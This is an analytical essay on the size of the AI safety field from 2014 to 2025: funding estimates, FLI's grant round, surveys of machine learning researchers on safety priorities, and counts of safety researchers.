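The FHI figure was £700,000 in the original and came from notes of a conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the institute's projects. MIRI's came from its own blog. One is a budget and the other is income, and they are for different years, so their sum is only a rough total. The review describes itself as a shallow investigation, meant to help decide whether to investigate further.

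Farquhar's total for the same two institutes in 2014 is $1.75 million, about half a million less than the two amounts combined, probably because he counted only what they spent on AI rather than everything they raised. Either way, the whole organised effort cost roughly $2 million that year.

### What 300 applications showed

FLI's first grant round is the best evidence on whether the field lacked money or interested people. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, called the response of about 300 applicants overwhelming, given the short notice and the unusual topic. They asked for roughly $100 million, about seventeen times the $6 million of Musk's gift on offer in this round. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to send full proposals.

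In July FLI picked 37 teams to share about $7 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy. It kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas proved most promising. The Malay Mail (2015) quoted Tegmark as saying that until then "all the investments have been about making the systems more intelligent". This was nearly true in dollar terms, though MIRI and FHI might have disputed it.

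Open Philanthropy, which followed the selection closely, found much less than $100 million worth of safety research awaiting funding. FLI had polled its reviewers and passed on an estimate of how many high-quality proposals had come in. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and thought them strong overall, but found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the estimate had implied. They noted as a source of tension that FLI was also asking them for money at the time. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the review panel considered among the strongest.

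Money was only narrowly the limit in 2015, since increasing the $6 million by a fifth was enough to fund all the best proposals. The other requests, worth about $90 million, are not evidence that the proposed work would have been good. Not all the winning projects addressed the control problem. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists a study of AI's economic effects and a project on human control of weapons alongside MIRI's work on superintelligent systems.

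The way FLI offered the money affected who wanted it. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy's staff that they were thinking of withdrawing because the proposals were long and the grants small. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Deep learning, then the most active part of AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Larger grants with longer deadlines might have brought in better proposals, so the shortage of very strong ones may have been partly due to a lack of money.

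The balance had shifted further by 2017. Wiblin wrote that technical research had "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers", although unconventional groups such as MIRI still had trouble raising money because they couldn't get academic grants. Daniel Dewey, who had earlier left Google to work with Bostrom, was Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. In his 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, he said that few other funders had come in and that the problem still looked highly neglected.

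A problem can have surplus funding and still be neglected when there are few people to give the money to. Dewey described a chicken-and-egg problem. A research field needs professors who can supervise students, students who want to work on the subject, and workshops where they can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. Money could help with technical research, because university AI departments already had people with the right skills. But he said Open Philanthropy was not really sure how to build a field for the strategic side, which concerns how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI.

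### Farquhar's study

The most careful count from the period is *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017). Farquhar measured money rather than people or output because he thought it was a little more objective and easier to find out. He included the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) from machine superintelligence. He listed projects that described themselves that way or that people in the field pointed out to him. For organisations that also did other work, he estimated what proportion of their projects concerned AI safety.

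He tried to count money in the year when the work happened. FLI announced its grants in 2015, for example, but universities take months to pass money on, so he assumed that grantees spent nothing that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. If he included the whole round of about $7 million, the grants accounted for $2.6 million of spending in 2016, about two fifths of the field's total.

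Companies did not publish safety budgets, so Farquhar asked some of their researchers, and some people outside the companies, how much time individuals spent on safety. He estimated spending at $300,000 for each full-time researcher, a figure meant to cover salary, overheads and computing. He called the method very loose.

His estimates, in millions of dollars, were:

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
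|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Elsewhere in the study, he forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. The 2017 entries also add up to slightly less than the total, presumably because of rounding.

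Spending nearly doubled in 2015 and exactly doubled in 2016. The number of organisations grew faster, from essentially two in 2014 to more than 50 with some kind of safety programme in 2016. Most of them must have been tiny, because MIRI accounted for more than a quarter of the money in 2016, leaving the other 50 or so with less than $100,000 each on average.

The teams were small as well. These are Farquhar's estimates for the end of 2016:

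- MIRI had 7 research fellows and was the largest technical group.
- Google DeepMind probably came next, with 3 to 4 FTE, most of whom had joined at the very end of the year.
- OpenAI and Google Brain probably had 0.5 to 1.5 FTE.

The DeepMind number came from what people had heard about hiring, and the company had not confirmed it. It isn't clear whether the last range is for each company or both together. Either way, the world's four best-known technical groups had between 10 and 14 researchers in total.

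Farquhar's figure of $1.6 million for company spending in 2016 is probably too high, unless he knew of safety researchers at other companies. At $300,000 per person, it would pay for a little over five people for a whole year. The three companies had between 3.5 and 7 FTE at the end of December, and several of those people had only just started.

He himself pointed out a more general problem with the company figures. Several important researchers had moved from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI. He estimated that someone who went from a poorly funded non-profit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much in his model, whether or not they did ten times as much good work. Some of the growth in spending therefore came from paying the same people more.

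Most of the growth remains even with a lower estimate of what each company researcher cost. At $100,000 each instead of $300,000, company spending in 2016 would have been about $0.5 million and the total about $5.5 million, more than three times the total for 2014.

Some of his other numbers are rough. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20 percent, but in his table they rose by 61 percent between 2015 and 2016. He also warned that he might have missed organisations, or counted some money twice when one funder gave it to another to hand out.

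### The work that Farquhar left out

The most important caveat is that he excluded people who worked on verification (proving that a system meets its specification), control, auditing or transparency for reasons other than the risk from superintelligence. He also excluded near-term AI policy. He thought such work might well prove relevant, but it took place across mainstream computer science, where he had no good way to judge its relevance or find its budgets.

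As a result, the same research could be counted or left out depending on who paid for it. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University won an FLI grant to make AI systems explain their decisions to people, and Farquhar's data included her project because FLI funded it. If a colleague had built a similar system on a government grant so that engineers could find faults in robots, the data would have excluded it.

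This could change the total a lot because the field was so small. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds much of the country's academic computer science, had a budget of about $195 million in 2016 for the division that covers AI. If 3 percent of that had gone to work that helped with the control problem, counting it would have added nearly $6 million and almost doubled Farquhar's figure. Nobody knows the actual proportion, which could have been 0.3 percent or 30 percent.

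His totals are therefore reasonable estimates of what one community spent on a problem it had set out to solve. They are a lower bound, possibly a very low one, on the amount of useful research. People who quoted them often did not mention this distinction.

### One forecast behind several figures

Several sources from this period and later give a figure of about $9 million. Critch compared it with world GDP, and Wiblin gave it as global spending for 2017. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, quoted a "grand total" of $9.09 million from Farquhar and criticised him and others for leaving out academic work.

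These estimates are not independent, because they all come from one forecast by Farquhar. Critch's figure came from Farquhar's database, and Leech's is the 2017 total in Farquhar's table. Wiblin's $9 million for 2017 and $3 million for 2015 match the same table, and his employer was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which first published the study. Farquhar had described the forecast as "a very loose guess", and he had not asked the new research centres how fast they could hire.

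Farquhar's forecast is $9.09 million in his table and $10.5 million in his charts. Most of the difference comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran courses in clear thinking that some people in the field had attended. It had not published its plans for 2017, so Farquhar left it out of the table but assumed $1 million for it in the charts. He doesn't explain the remaining difference of about $0.4 million.

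Critch divided the $9 million into $5 million for technical research and $4 million for everything else, whereas Farquhar's table has $5.66 million and about $3.4 million. Critch listed 44 projects and Farquhar more than 50 organisations. Critch may have used an earlier copy of the database or sorted the projects differently. He also wrote in early 2017 that humanity "is spending" $9 million, though spending in the latest full year had been $6.56 million.

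These discrepancies would not have changed anybody's mind, since a person who thinks $9 million is absurdly little will think the same of $6.56 million or $10.5 million. But a single large grant could move the total noticeably. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, after recommending $500,000 in 2016. The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, about a seventh of the whole forecast.

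Expected budgets were even less reliable. Wiblin wrote that CHAI, the new centre at Berkeley, had several million dollars a year, but Farquhar expected universities worldwide to spend a total of $1.48 million on technical safety research in 2017. He was counting money spent, and a new centre can't spend much until it has hired people.

### One dollar in 760

Small budgets seemed alarming mainly by comparison with what the world was spending to make AI more capable. Wiblin put that at over 100 times as much. A more dramatic comparison uses a number from AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, which valued equity deals with AI startups at about $5 billion in 2016:

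$5 billion ÷ $6.56 million ≈ 760

On this measure, investors put about $760 into AI startups for every dollar spent on safety, which would make the safety share about 0.13 percent. However, the measure compares money invested with money spent, which are different kinds of amounts.

AI Impacts took the $5 billion figure from CB Insights, a firm that tracks investment in startups, and said it had not checked the data. CB Insights counted more than 550 companies that used AI as a core part of their products, including companies in healthcare, advertising and finance, and one that searched a wine database by image. The year's largest deal was Volkswagen's $300 million investment in Gett, an Israeli ride-hailing app that used AI to help send cars to customers. That was about 46 times the entire safety field's spending, and probably little of it paid for research into general AI. Investors' money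 also pays for sales staff, offices and advertising, and a company may take several years to spend it.

All of this inflates the ratio of 760 between capabilities research and safety research. But the $5 billion also leaves out most of the organisations that people in the safety field were worried about. Figures of this type miss research inside companies, the big listed technology firms and government funding, according to Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence*. DeepMind belonged to Google by 2016, and OpenAI was a non-profit living on donations, so neither would have added to the total. The South Korean government's plan to spend about $840 million on AI by 2020 wouldn't have counted either. These data therefore don't show whether the true ratio was higher or lower than 760.

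Academic research grants are a closer match for what the safety organisations were doing. The NSF division with the $195 million budget also paid for work on databases and on how people use computers. When Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick looked at its 2011 budget, they guessed that about a third went to AI proper. The same guess for 2016 gives the last row here:

| Spending in 2016 | Amount | Multiple of $6.56 million |
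|---|---|---|
| Equity deals with AI startups, worldwide | About $5 billion | 760 |
| NSF division that includes AI | $195 million | 30 |
| A third of that, for AI proper | $65 million | 10 |

The lower rows err in the other direction, because they compare grants from one agency in one country with worldwide safety spending that includes strategy and outreach. For universities alone, the ratio of the $65 million to Farquhar's $1.22 million for technical safety research is about 53 to 1.

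Calculating a proper ratio would require the research budgets of Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and the other large companies, split between work that made AI more capable and everything else. Without that data, 760 is best treated as a striking figure with a poor denominator. The more modest claim that the world spent at least ten times as much on AI research as on AI safety is much easier to defend, since a third of the budget of one division of an American agency is enough to support it.

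## What surveyed AI researchers said about priorities

Most of the people who counted AI safety researchers worked in the field or funded it. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed a much wider group for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues in machine learning, and 352 (21 percent) replied in May and June 2016.

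The survey team had ties to the AI safety field. Several members worked at AI Impacts or FHI, and FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy supported the project. The team tried to avoid attracting only people who already cared about AI risk, so the invitation offered payment and didn't mention the survey's subject. They kept the survey to about 12 minutes by giving each person a random selection of the questions.

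### Nearly half wanted more safety research

Of the researchers who answered, 48 percent said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it did at the time, and 12 percent said "less" or "much less". Most of the rest chose "about the same".

Only 167 people answered this question, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the later surveys in the series. The 48 percent figure therefore has a margin of error of nearly eight points either way. That sample is too small to show whether supporters were a majority in 2016, but they clearly outnumbered opponents.

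What they supported was quite broad. The full wording is in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Safety research meant any AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than at improving their capabilities, beyond what better capabilities would achieve anyway. The question gave four examples:

- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety
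- research on long-term existential risks
- formal verification specific to AI
- policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits

Someone who wanted stricter checks on self-driving cars could answer "more" without ever having worried about a superintelligent machine.

### Most thought Russell's problem could wait

A separate set of questions, much closer to the control problem, began with Stuart Russell's summary of why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. His first two points, familiar from Bostrom's paperclip machine, are that the system's goal may be wrong and that it has reason to protect itself and acquire resources. The third is that, in Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," because a system that optimises some things while ignoring others will often push the ignored ones to extremes.

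When asked whether this pointed at an important problem, 34 percent of respondents called the problem important, 5 percent put it among the most important in the field, and 31 percent called it moderately important. The remaining 30 percent thought it was unimportant or not a real problem.

The next question was how valuable it was to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI. 63 percent of respondents said less valuable or much less valuable, and about 8 percent said more valuable.

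People drew different conclusions from these answers. AI Impacts saw "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, and pointed out that a third of researchers thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems, though most of that third chose "as valuable" rather than a higher rating. Scott Alexander's reading fits the numbers better. In a review of the survey on his blog Slate Star Codex, he took the answers to mean that researchers found serious problems with AI goals plausible but saw little point in working on them yet.

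### How one person could hold both views

At least about 11 percent of researchers probably wanted more safety research and also thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on than other problems, since the shares holding each view, 48 percent and 63 percent, add up to 111 percent. The true overlap could be much larger. The two questions went to randomly selected groups that overlapped only partly but should have been much alike.

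The simplest explanation is that the two questions were about different work. The first question's definition of safety research included interpretability, verification and policy, while the second question was about one specific argument. A researcher could want a lot more safety research and still have little interest in that argument.

The questions also used different comparisons. Suppose a researcher believes that 20 out of 10,000 people in AI work on safety and that 100 should. That researcher would answer "much more" to the first question, but would still want 99 percent of the field to work on something else and might well rank safety below many other topics. The two answers are consistent if "valuable" refers to a topic as a whole. A funder like Open Philanthropy, however, would want to know what one more researcher would achieve. If "valuable" means that, the answers are harder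 to reconcile, because somebody who wants to move people into safety should think they would do more good there. The answers could still be compatible if society paid for extra safety researchers without taking anyone from other AI work, but the survey did not specify where the extra researchers would come from.

The word "today" in the question may also have affected the answers. Respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. The survey defined this as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's definition. Respondents asked directly for the chance within ten years typically said 1 percent. Someone with that forecast may think Russell's problem is important and still prefer to leave it for later, much as Ng did.

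Difficulty probably explains less. A third of respondents thought the problem harder than others in AI, but a quarter thought it easier.

The 48 percent is therefore good evidence that machine learning researchers did not consider safety research a waste of money, but poor evidence that they agreed with Bostrom or Russell about how urgent the control problem was. The 63 percent suggests that most did not agree.

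### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Before these results came out, a smaller poll had caused a public argument. Etzioni, the sceptical head of the Allen Institute, suspected that the dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey were too early. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for significant work in AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey had one question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The question came after Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

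Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 percent:

| Answer | Fellows | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5 |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5 |
| Never | 20 | 25 |

The respondents included well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. One respondent, whom Inverse quoted anonymously, wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

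Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He combined the last two groups and concluded that over 92 percent of respondents put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

The magazine then ran a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. They objected that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat to humanity, but had inferred respondents' views on it from when they expected superintelligence. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so the article had in effect counted him among those who were not worried. Bostrom thought the dates in his own survey were too early, and had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being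 close. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects were more than 25 years away. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

They were right about the question, and their objection is enough to discredit the headline, but their own evidence that experts were worried was weak. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that only 29 of the 100 replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

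Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, thought Etzioni's poll could support few conclusions because it did not specify how sure a fellow had to be before giving a date. The fellows' answers looked similar to those in Müller and Bostrom's survey if "when do you think" meant the year by which superintelligence was 90 percent likely, but otherwise there was no good way to compare them.

Etzioni's suspicion about the dates seems to have been correct. The largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 of 170 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. They were more willing to reply than the other groups and typically gave earlier dates. When Walsh put a very similar question to 200 authors from two broader AI conferences in early 2017, the median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061, compared with 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

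Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but said they still differed on many details. The difference was perhaps smaller than the headlines suggested. Etzioni told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 to 100 years, but he objected to treating it as urgent.

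Dafoe also co-authored Grace's survey, which had finished collecting answers in June and did ask about risk. Its median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Etzioni's poll could not settle the argument for either side, but Grace's survey suggests that many researchers expected AI to go well and still took the chance of disaster seriously.

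### From 48 to 70 percent

Three later surveys repeated the question about priorities, with some changes:

| Survey | Answers to the question | Response rate to the survey (%) | "More" or "much more" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 21 | 48 |
| 2019 | Up to 524 | 17 | 68 |
| 2022 | 263 | 17 | 68 |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 15 | 70 |

(Published figures for the same survey differ by a point or so. For 2016 they range from 47 to 49 percent, and AI Impacts first gave 69 percent for 2022.)

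The 2019 result is the hardest to compare with the others. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) defined safety research as work that makes AI more reliable, easier to trust and more likely to do what its operator intends. Their examples were interpretability, robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and making systems do what their operators really want. The definition no longer mentioned existential risk or policy, and it no longer contrasted safety research with research on capabilities.

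It's hard to oppose trustworthy AI, and a researcher could support it just to make products work better. Zhang and colleagues warned that the rise since 2016 might be due to the new definition.

Their respondents' other answers suggest that many were thinking of more immediate problems. When asked to rate issues for companies and governments to manage over the next ten years, they gave some of the highest ratings to bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, data privacy and mass surveillance. They rated keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" lower than the American public did.

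The 2022 survey is more helpful because it returned to the 2016 definition and examples and again sampled authors from the same two conferences. The share wanting more safety research was 19 or 20 percentage points higher than in 2016. Chance could explain at most about half of that increase, so opinion had shifted among the people who answer such surveys.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers how much AI safety research should be prioritized compared with its current level. The share answering "much more" rose from 14 percent in 2016 to 33 percent in 2022, while the share answering "more" stayed at 35 percent. "About the same" fell from 38 to 20 percent, and the share who wanted less safety research hardly changed, going from 13 to 11 percent. Support seems to have grown mainly among people who had been content with the existing level of priority.

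For 2023 the organisers added four more publication venues and received 2,778 replies, about half of which answered this question. They gave half of the people who answered it an extra example of safety research, on finding and reducing bias in AI models, but this made no difference to the answers. This is mild evidence that people respond to the general idea of safety research rather than to the examples, which would make the 2019 figure a little easier to trust. It also means the 70 percent figure is little help in working out which kind of safety research they wanted.

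The rise in support for safety research doesn't match changes in when respondents expected advanced AI. Between 2016 and 2022, support rose by about 20 points, while the combined forecast for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was released, the forecast moved 13 years closer, to 2047, but support rose by two points. Declining optimism is a more plausible explanation. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome halved between 2016 and 2022, from 20 to 10 percent, although the figure for "extremely bad" stayed at 5 percent.

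### Russell's problem in the later surveys

Opinion on Russell's argument changed too:

| Answer (% of respondents) | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important problems | 39 | 58 |
| Less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63 | 40 |
| More valuable to work on today | 8 | 27 |
| Harder than other problems | 33 | 57 |

These answers are stronger evidence than the 70 percent figure that researchers had moved towards the concerns of 2016, because the questions are about the control problem itself. Even so, in 2022 the respondents who thought the problem less valuable to work on than other problems still outnumbered those who thought it more valuable. In 2023, 54 percent called the problem very important or among the most important, but respondents again did not generally think it more valuable to work on than others.

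The 2023 survey also asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research. Fifty-five percent of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". The question doesn't specify whose concerns, and respondents may have been thinking of the general public rather than experts like Russell. But this is another case where researchers could support more safety research without agreeing with the people who were most worried.

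Other parts of the field may have been less concerned. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers in which 36 percent agreed, and 64 percent disagreed, that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The question was about plausibility rather than priorities, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

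### The people who did not reply

Between 79 and 85 percent of the researchers invited to each of these surveys did not reply. In 2016, respondents had fewer citations on average than a sample of non-respondents (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues considered the differences small. Zhang's respondents in 2019 also had fewer citations, and a third were still doing their PhDs, compared with a fifth of non-respondents. The surveys therefore somewhat overrepresent junior researchers. Etzioni's fellows were much more senior.

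Only a fairly large response bias would overturn the main result for 2023. With a 15 percent response rate and 70 percent of respondents in favour, researchers as a whole would lack a majority only if fewer than about 46 percent of non-respondents agreed, a gap of 24 points. A gap of that size is possible if the subject influenced who replied, but the organisers had again said little about it in advance. They looked for signs of such a bias and found none large enough to matter much. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so the replies did not come mainly from enthusiasts.

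In a forum discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), Zach Stein-Perlman, who helped analyse the survey, said there was "no good way to determine bias" from the MIRI logo, the Oxford logo or the wording of the email. Researchers who recognised either institution might have guessed what the survey was about, which could have made them more or less likely to respond.

### What "more" means

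All of these surveys asked whether safety research should be prioritized more or less than it was at the time, and the field was much larger in 2023 than in 2016. A researcher who wanted the field to be three times its 2016 size would have answered "much more" in 2016 and might have been satisfied a few years later. The share wanting more rose, although it should have fallen if opinions had stayed the same while the field grew. The amount of safety research that researchers wanted therefore probably grew faster than the amount they thought existed.

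The surveys did not tell respondents how many safety researchers there were or what they cost, and many respondents can't have known. Their answers therefore depended on how much safety research they thought existed. Some may also have compared safety with capabilities research, which was growing quickly too, and answered "more" because they felt safety was falling behind.

The answers don't show how much respondents thought should be spent on safety either. Someone who wanted ten percent more money for it and someone who wanted twice as much could both tick "more". Respondents didn't have to say what society should give up in return. Seventy percent support for "more" is compatible with a safety share of 2 percent or 30 percent, so it can't be used to check Jones's estimates of how much to spend.

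### What researchers knew about the subject

Few of these surveys tested whether respondents knew the arguments they were judging. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did so with 111 people, mostly academics, out of 1,090 he had emailed. He asked how well they knew several ideas from safety research and from ordinary machine learning. These are the shares who had never heard of an idea or had only heard of it:

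| Concept | Percent |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge) | 58 |
| Instrumental convergence (very different goals lead to similar steps, such as self-preservation) | 63 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they knew more and thought longer) | 77 |
| Logistic regression | 2 |
| Markov random fields | 41 |

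Instrumental convergence is the second step of Russell's argument. In Field's table, 37 percent of the experts knew at least a little about it. The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21 percent, which can't be right if the table is. On either figure, most of these experts did not know the term, though they might have recognised the idea from a description like Russell's. Specialist terms are also a demanding test, since four in ten didn't know much about Markov random fields, which are part of their own subject.

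The least worried participants were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Field concluded that advocates should start by explaining the basic ideas. That may help, but a survey taken at one moment can't show that ignorance causes the lack of worry. The lack of worry could also cause the ignorance, since people who find the question silly have less reason to read about it than people who are already worried. About 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, who naturally knew the terms and were more worried than the rest.

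Field's respondents gave mixed answers, as the 2016 respondents had. Before he showed them any arguments, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42 percent agreed that general AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19 percent agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require general AI, such as a power grid failure. Others may have felt that somebody should be concerned, but not necessarily them.

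## Counts of people and money after 2017

Nobody repeated Farquhar's study of the field's budgets. Most later counts of safety researchers come from 80,000 Hours or from Stephen McAleese, who posted his on the forums where people in the field discuss their work. Each source used the other's numbers, so the two are not independent.

Few counts cover the years in between. In September 2018, a spreadsheet in a Google group run by 80,000 Hours listed 37 researchers who focused on safety, not counting those at MIRI, and 38 others who worked on safety part time.

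### From 300 people to 400

In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce the existential risk from AI, and was 90 percent sure that the true number lay between 100 and 1,500. That December it raised the estimate to 400 and narrowed the 90 percent interval to between 200 and 1,000. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, explained that the estimate changed because he had spent about two days on the second one, compared with three or four hours on the first, and not because the field had suddenly grown by a third.

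Hilton tried to count full-time equivalents. He included researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on the risk, and left out people who were still training for such work. He also left out work that might help only indirectly, which excluded a lot of wider research on AI safety and ethics. He then made three separate estimates:

| Starting point | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Strategy and governance FTE (90% interval) |
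|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's model, which includes academics | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

He combined the three figures by taking their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. This gives about 312 for technical work and 107 for the rest, or roughly 400 in total. An ordinary average would have given about 460, because the large figure from Leech's model would have counted for more.

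The database was an unreliable basis for counting researchers. A reader of McAleese's 2022 post pointed out that the database lacked several well-known researchers and whole organisations, including the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Hilton knew that it might omit some people, count others twice or include people who had left the field. His estimate of about 800 people in supporting roles was very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 2,357.

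Hilton didn't think more work on the estimate was worthwhile, because a field of 300 and a field of 400 are both very small. That is sensible for a careers adviser but less helpful to anybody who wants to know how fast the field is growing, since about two days of work changed the estimate by as much as a year or so of growth might have. One reader asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand FTE seemed the minimum, based on what it had taken to solve similar problems.

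### McAleese's count in 2022

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) lists organisations and estimates how many people worked full time on safety at each. McAleese relied on staff pages where they existed, and otherwise asked people who worked there, looked at who was publishing, or used LinkedIn. He counted only work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI as safety, so he excluded research on self-driving cars or biased algorithms.

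He counted about 300 technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones, who worked on subjects such as policy and governance. The technical researchers included about 80 people who belonged to none of the listed organisations. He found them by going through everyone who had posted during a period of about six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research.

Other estimates from 2022 put the technical field at 100 to 200 people. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had estimated 100 by multiplying about ten groups by about ten researchers each. McAleese's higher number seems to come mainly from a more thorough search. His non-technical figure is less reliable. One reader checked the list, found several institutes where few people worked on these risks, and thought 55 was more accurate. McAleese lowered some of the entries, but the post still gives a total of about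 100.

### About 1,100 in 2025

Three years later, McAleese (2025) made a new estimate from a longer list of organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He used Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI search tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites himself to estimate how many staff they had. Where only some of the staff worked on safety, he guessed the fraction who did.

The technical list has 629 FTE, of whom 604 were at groups still active in September 2025. The largest groups were the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with 31. MIRI and FHI had done almost all the work in 2014, but by then FHI had closed and MIRI had moved to the non-technical list, as an advocacy organisation with five people. McAleese put the non-technical total at 500 FTE, although the entries in his published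 table add up to 489.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two counts | Yearly growth according to McAleese's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTE | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical FTE | 100 | 500 | 71% | 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | |

At McAleese's growth rate of 21 percent a year, the technical field doubles in about 3.6 years. At 26 percent, the rate the two counts show, it doubles in three. How McAleese got the lower rate matters more than the difference between them.

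He fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical FTE in each year from 2010 to 2025. But he had no staff numbers for the earlier years, so he gave every organisation its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. His data therefore include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when it was a new start-up. The groups on his list that existed by 2016 total 108 FTE, and growth from 108 to 604 over nine years is indeed 21 percent a year. But Farquhar had found between 10 and 14 researchers at the four best-known technical groups at the end of 2016, so the field can't have had anything like 108 unless most of them worked elsewhere.

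The early part of the curve is much too high, and its growth rate is probably too low. Todd thought there were about 30 technical researchers in 2017. Growth from 30 to McAleese's count of 604 would be about 45 percent a year, but that is probably too high, because Todd counted more narrowly than McAleese did. Todd's own figures, 30 in 2017 and 100 in 2022, give a rate of 27 percent a year.

Comparing 2022 with 2025 avoids the problem of the early years but has others. McAleese's 2022 list had about 20 technical organisations, but 39 of those on the 2025 list had started by the end of 2022, so some of the apparent growth comes from groups he missed the first time. The later list also covers a wider range of risks, including misuse, and can include companies that sell AI security. However, it has no equivalent of the 80 unaffiliated people counted in 2022, which makes the growth look smaller.

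At least some of the growth is real, because about 240 of the 604 technical FTE worked at organisations that began in 2023 or later, including the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research.

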